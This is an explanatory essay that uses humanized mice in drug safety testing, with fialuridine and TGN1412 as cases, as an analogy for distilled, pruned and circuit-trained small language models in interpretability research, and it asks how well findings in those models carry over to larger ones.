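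Direct access would also let interpretability researchers collect the data that toxicologists lack. Most replications start with something found in one model and look for it in another. They show how often positive findings carry over, but not how often a large model has a mechanism that the small one lacks. To measure both, researchers could list claims in advance and test each in both models, including those that failed in the small one. They could then calculate the sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios of small models as predictors of large ones.

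## Humanized animals and small models built to resemble large ones

Fialuridine passed safety tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys before it killed patients, so tests in a fifth ordinary species might well have missed the danger too. Researchers can instead use a humanized mouse, which has a human gene, human cells or human tissue, to study one human part inside a living animal. Interpretability researchers can similarly give a small language model a property of the large model that they suspect matters.

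### Three ways to humanize a mouse

The smallest change is to insert a human gene, so that the mouse makes the human version of one protein.

To give a mouse human immune cells, researchers start with a strain that has almost no immune system and so can't reject them. According to *Humanized Mouse Models of Bacterial Infections*, the cells can come from adult blood, from blood-forming stem cells, or from fetal bone marrow, liver and thymus. Adult blood supplies mature T cells within about two weeks. Stem cells take months but produce more types of immune cell.

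Human liver cells need room to grow, so researchers also damage the mouse's own liver. *In Vivo Mouse Models for Hepatitis B Virus Infection and Their Application* describes one strain in which human cells can make up 70% of the liver, but the mice sometimes bleed to death. In another strain, TK-NOG, a viral gene makes the mouse's liver cells vulnerable to the drug ganciclovir. A brief course kills them, and transplanted human cells grow in their place.

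| Change | What researchers can test | What stays mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | Drugs that bind only to the human protein | Everything the protein interacts with |
| Human immune cells | Drugs that act on human immune cells | Other organs, and many of the signals that immune cells need to develop |
| Human liver cells | How people break down a drug, direct liver damage, hepatitis B infection | Other organs, and any remaining mouse liver cells |

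The liver breaks down most drugs, and the products can be more harmful than the drug. *Investigation of Biotransformation Pathways in a Chimeric Mouse with a Humanized Liver* explains that ordinary animals reveal little about the dangers of a product that only people make. In mice with humanized livers, the remaining mouse cells also break drugs down, which can obscure the result. *Humanized liver TK-NOG mice with functional deletion of hepatic murine cytochrome P450s* describes mice bred to reduce this problem by disabling a major group of the mouse liver's own drug-processing enzymes.

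### Fialuridine

*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1993 trial in which 15 people with hepatitis B began a planned six-month course of fialuridine. The first eight weeks were promising, but by week 13 the investigators had stopped the trial. Seven participants developed liver failure, of whom five died and two needed emergency transplants.

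The highest dose in the trial was 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dogs had tolerated 12 times that for 90 days, monkeys 100 times for 30 days, and rats 2,000 times for 30 days. One possible reason the animals tolerated more is that human mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, have a protein that lets the drug in. Rodent mitochondria appear to lack it, though this alone doesn't explain why dogs and monkeys were unharmed.

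Some of the tests may also have been too short. None of the five participants who took fialuridine for less than four weeks showed toxicity. The review *TGN1412* describes an earlier pilot study in which 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks with no initial sign of liver damage. A 30-day test could therefore have missed the danger even in people. But short tests can't be the whole explanation, because in a study after the trial, rats tolerated a very high dose for ten weeks.

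Xu and colleagues gave 400 mg/kg of the drug a day to TK-NOG mice whose livers were more than 90% human. By the third day the mice were lethargic, and several had jaundice. One of the 15 died, and the researchers stopped treatment on day 4. A blood marker of liver damage was 11 times as high as in mice of the same strain with ordinary livers, which tolerated the dose for 14 days. Only the human parts of the livers looked abnormal under the microscope.

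Toxicity was still detectable at 2.5 mg/kg, ten times the trial's top dose by body weight. But mice generally need more of a drug per kilogram than people do for the same effect. A dose of 2.5 mg/kg would be roughly equivalent to the trial's top dose under the adjustment Xu and colleagues used for another drug. This makes the result more impressive than the comparison by weight suggests.

The other drug, sofosbuvir, is a related antiviral that doesn't harm people's livers. It didn't harm the humanized mice either, even at about ten times the adjusted human dose. The results in mice matched those in people for one harmful drug and one harmless one. Two drugs are far too few to estimate how often tests in these mice would miss a harmful drug or wrongly flag a harmless one.

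### TGN1412

TGN1412 is an antibody that strongly activates T cells by binding to a protein on their surface called CD28. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers received it in its first human trial. All six suffered multiple organ failure after their immune cells released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines, though *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they all survived. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (Weißmüller, Kronhart and colleagues, 2016) reports that macaques had received up to 500 times the volunteers' dose without signs of toxicity.

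Macaques had seemed a suitable species. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed that the outer part of CD28 is identical in macaques and people, and that TGN1412 binds similarly to T cells from both. But macaque T cells did not produce the rise in calcium that normally follows activation. The matching sequence and similar binding were not enough to show that the drug would work the same way in both species.

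The usual explanation concerns effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to threats the body has met before. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports that these cells drove the reaction in the volunteers but don't carry CD28 in macaques. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers have underestimated the role of TGN1412's other end, the Fc region, which also has to attach to receptors on other cells for TGN1412 to activate T cells.

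Earlier rodent studies had instead changed the drug to suit the animal, using an antibody that binds to rat CD28. The antibody expanded a type of T cell that calms inflammation, which made the treatment look beneficial.

Weißmüller and colleagues instead gave TGN1412 to mice carrying immune cells from adult human blood, at about 1.6 times the trial's dose after adjusting for body size. The mice released human cytokines, lost about 60% of the human white cells from their blood, and became fatally ill within two to six hours. Neither salt solution nor Herceptin, an antibody with a different target, caused this loss.

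The source of the human cells mattered because, as Weißmüller and colleagues note, mice humanized with stem cells would lack effector memory T cells. A researcher might have preferred those mice because they have more types of human immune cell, but the reaction might not have appeared in them.

### Predictions in advance, and other limits

In both cases, researchers already knew what harm to look for. *Advancements in stem cell-derived hepatocyte-like cell models for hepatotoxicity testing* reports that liver damage in humanized mice has resembled the damage in people, but its example, troglitazone, was also withdrawn because it had harmed patients. Xu and colleagues cite a study that used TK-NOG mice to examine how a drug in development would interact with another before people took the two together. That study came closer to a real prediction, but it concerned how the body processes drugs,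 not an unexpected toxicity.

In a fairer test, the researchers would assess many drugs, both harmful and harmless, without knowing which were which. Even better, they could publish predictions for drugs about to enter human trials.

Each type of mouse also fails to show some kinds of harm. The fialuridine mice had almost no immune system, so they couldn't reveal liver damage caused by an immune reaction. Fialuridine also damaged patients' pancreases, and a mouse whose only human organ is the liver might not show that damage.

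Mature human T cells eventually attack the mouse's tissues, a condition called graft-versus-host disease. *Stepwise Evolution of Immunodeficient Mouse Models* reports that this limits experiments with human blood cells to about 4–6 weeks, too short to detect a harm that takes two months to appear. Removing the mouse proteins that provoke the attack extends the limit to 8–12 weeks, but may weaken the human T cells.

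Mice given human stem cells last longer, but their immune systems are incomplete. *Models of high-grade serous carcinoma of tubo-ovarian origin* describes several gaps, including poorly matured B cells and underdeveloped natural killer cells. It adds that the immune cells and the tumour in a cancer study often come from different people, which can itself provoke an immune response. *Beyond the blood-brain barrier* describes strains with added human genes that help some of the missing cells develop.

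Donors are another source of variation. In Weißmüller and colleagues' experiments, human cells failed to reach the required level in 12% of mice, and the researchers used a single donor within each experiment to keep comparisons fair. Xu and colleagues used liver cells from six donors, all aged three or younger. A drug reaction found with one donor's cells needs checking with cells from other donors, just as a circuit found in a model trained with one seed needs checking in models trained with other seeds.

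### Giving a small model a large model's property

The comparison with humanized mice is only an analogy, because developers usually make small versions of large models to save computation, not to create better test subjects. The analogy still helps researchers think about which property a small model should share with the large one.

That property could be part of the architecture, such as grouped-query attention, or of the training data. Another option is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to possible next tokens.

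DistilGPT-2, the best-studied student model, has six layers, half as many as its teacher, GPT-2 small. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the two models on the indirect object and greater-than tasks.

GPT-2 ranked the right name higher in 94.8% of the indirect object sentences, while DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, and none of DistilGPT-2's heads worked as a Name Mover. On the greater-than task, DistilGPT-2 scored 87.3%, compared with GPT-2's 94.0%. A DistilGPT-2 head in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as an important GPT-2 head in layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. Two early heads that encode the starting year mattered in both models, though their effect was slightly smaller in DistilGPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not trace the path from those heads to the output, so they showed only that parts of the greater-than circuit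 survived.

They suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's six layers. Pythia-70M, which also has six layers, never learned the indirect object task either. But *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) reports that DistilBERT, another six-layer student, gives the correct name a logit 3.69 higher on average than the incorrect one, which counts against a simple limit on depth. DistilBERT can use words on both sides of a gap, which may make the task easier, so the question is still open.

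### Copied weights or copied behaviour

Haskins and Adams also matched individual heads in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The table gives each head as (layer, head number).

| Role | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numerals | (4,4) | (2,4) |
| Attending to the previous token | (4,11) | (2,11) |
| Moving numerals to the end | (7,11) | (3,11) |
| Finding the next item in a series | (9,1) | (4,1) |
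| Detecting a duplicate token | (0,1) | (0,5) |
| Induction | (5,5) | (3,10) |
| Moving names | (9,9) | (5,2) |

In each of the first four pairs, which were also the closest matches, the two heads have the same head number. By chance, we would expect only about 0.6 such pairs out of seven. DistilGPT-2 began training with weights copied from half of GPT-2's layers, so it probably inherited these heads instead of relearning them from GPT-2's outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the move from (9,1) to (4,1) an active remapping, but inheritance is a simpler explanation.

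However, copied heads didn't always keep their function. If layer 9 was one of the copied layers, as the match between GPT-2's (9,1) and DistilGPT-2's (4,1) suggests, DistilGPT-2 also started with a copy of the Name Mover (9,9), but that copy lost its function. Name Movers depend on S-Inhibition Heads, and half of GPT-2's S-Inhibition Heads are in layer 8, which DistilGPT-2 probably didn't receive.

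To separate the two explanations, researchers could train three six-layer models on the same text. The first would start from random weights and learn only from the text. The second would also learn from GPT-2's outputs, and the third would do the same but start from layers copied from GPT-2. The first model would be the control, like Xu and colleagues' mice with ordinary livers. Without it, researchers couldn't rule out that any small model would develop the same resemblance to GPT-2.

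### How far ablation results carry over

Haskins and Adams found that ablating a head usually did more damage in the student than in the teacher. When the models had to continue a series of numbers, ablating the head that finds the next item cut the logit difference by 35% in GPT-2 and 78% in its student, DistilGPT-2. Ablating a single component also did more damage in Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered performance by 2.20% on average, compared with 0.84% in Llama.

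Part of this gap arises because Minitron has half as many layers as Llama. If the same total effect were divided among half as many components, the average would double to 1.68%. The rest may be due to a loss of backup heads. Experiments on a student could therefore identify which components matter in its teacher but overestimate how much damage removing them would do.

Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score for comparing a teacher with its student. They pair each teacher component with the most similar one in the student, then calculate:

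alignment = average of [similarity × (1 − difference in influence)]

Influence is the harm done by ablating a component, scaled so that the most harmful ablation in each model has an influence of 1. DistilGPT-2 had an agreement score of 0.92 on the indirect object task even though it gets the task wrong. The score can be high because most components have little influence in either model, and each pair of low-influence components counts as almost complete agreement.

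### Transplanting a known circuit

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) is the closest equivalent to inserting a human gene into an animal. It trained smaller Llama models to reproduce known circuits in Llama 3 8B. In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

The researchers matched heads in the student and teacher models if ablating them left performance at a similar level. They then trained the student's matched heads to respond to prompts as the teacher's did. The similarity measure is 1 if two heads produce the same pattern of similarities and differences across prompts.

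| Measure in the 1B student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's answers | Trained on its answers and circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between matched heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of a successful transplant, because the training directly rewarded that similarity. The other two rows measure things the training didn't directly reward, and they also improved. Accuracy in the 3B student rose from 72% to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. When the researchers paired heads at random instead, accuracy fell to 63%.

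The small change from training on answers alone fits the pattern in DistilGPT-2. A student can learn to give similar answers without developing similar mechanisms, so studying a large model's circuit in a small one probably requires copying weights or training the circuit directly. But direct training only works if the student can already do the task to some extent and the teacher's circuit is known, so it can't reveal undiscovered mechanisms.

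### Pruned models

Pruning starts from the large model and removes weights, neurons or heads. In a second study, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 without retraining it and then tested the indirect object circuit. Removing the half of its heads with the smallest weights eliminated the Name Movers, and the model chose the right name 45.7% of the time.

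Removing 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 heads in the circuit in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. One Name Mover head put 65% of its attention on "John" and 5% on "Mary". Macaques failed as a test for TGN1412 in a similar way, because a part can be present and look intact without producing the same response.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, but their method removed the neurons with the smallest weights. Developers often retrain a model after pruning, which might repair such damage.

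In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to Gemma and Llama models before and after pruning. When they removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, using a method that accounts for how strongly each weight's input is active, 67% of features had a close match in the original model. Rare features survived more often than common ones.

These survival rates may be too high. Autoencoders fitted to the same unpruned model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons before and after pruning used the same autoencoder seed, so some features may match only because they started from the same random values. This is especially likely for rare features, because they get fewer updates during training. Comparing the original model's autoencoder with a pruned model's autoencoder from another seed would test this.

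Borobia and colleagues also applied an existing autoencoder to the pruned models. It still reconstructed almost all the variation in Gemma 3 1B's activations after pruning removed half the weights. But pruning had also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features still work together to predict text.

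Researchers can also alter a model to make its circuits easier to study. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains a small add-on to the original model so that one behaviour runs through fewer connections. It reports that the reduced circuit predicted the original model's errors better than an equally small circuit taken from the unaltered model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits that were much easier to understand. Their results on using this method to explain existing models are only preliminary.

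### When to alter a model and when to add one

Researchers can test another model to see how widely a finding holds, or alter a model to see whether a particular property makes a difference. Altering a model is more informative when the available models all lack that property. For example, no Pythia model has grouped-query attention, so testing more Pythia sizes can't reveal its effect. Similarly, testing more ordinary rats couldn't reveal what fialuridine does to human liver cells.

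Researchers can use this approach only if they already suspect which difference matters. The liver was a reasonable choice for a hepatitis drug, but it was much less obvious in 2006 that effector memory T cells would be decisive for TGN1412. When a finding fails in a new model family and nobody knows why, it is better to test several more families first. If the finding fails only in families with a certain property, researchers can then train two small models that differ only in that property.

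Altered models also can't support some claims. Researchers can use a student model trained to copy a circuit to show what the circuit does, but not to show that small models develop it on their own. To show that, they need to find the circuit in small models that nobody trained to have it.
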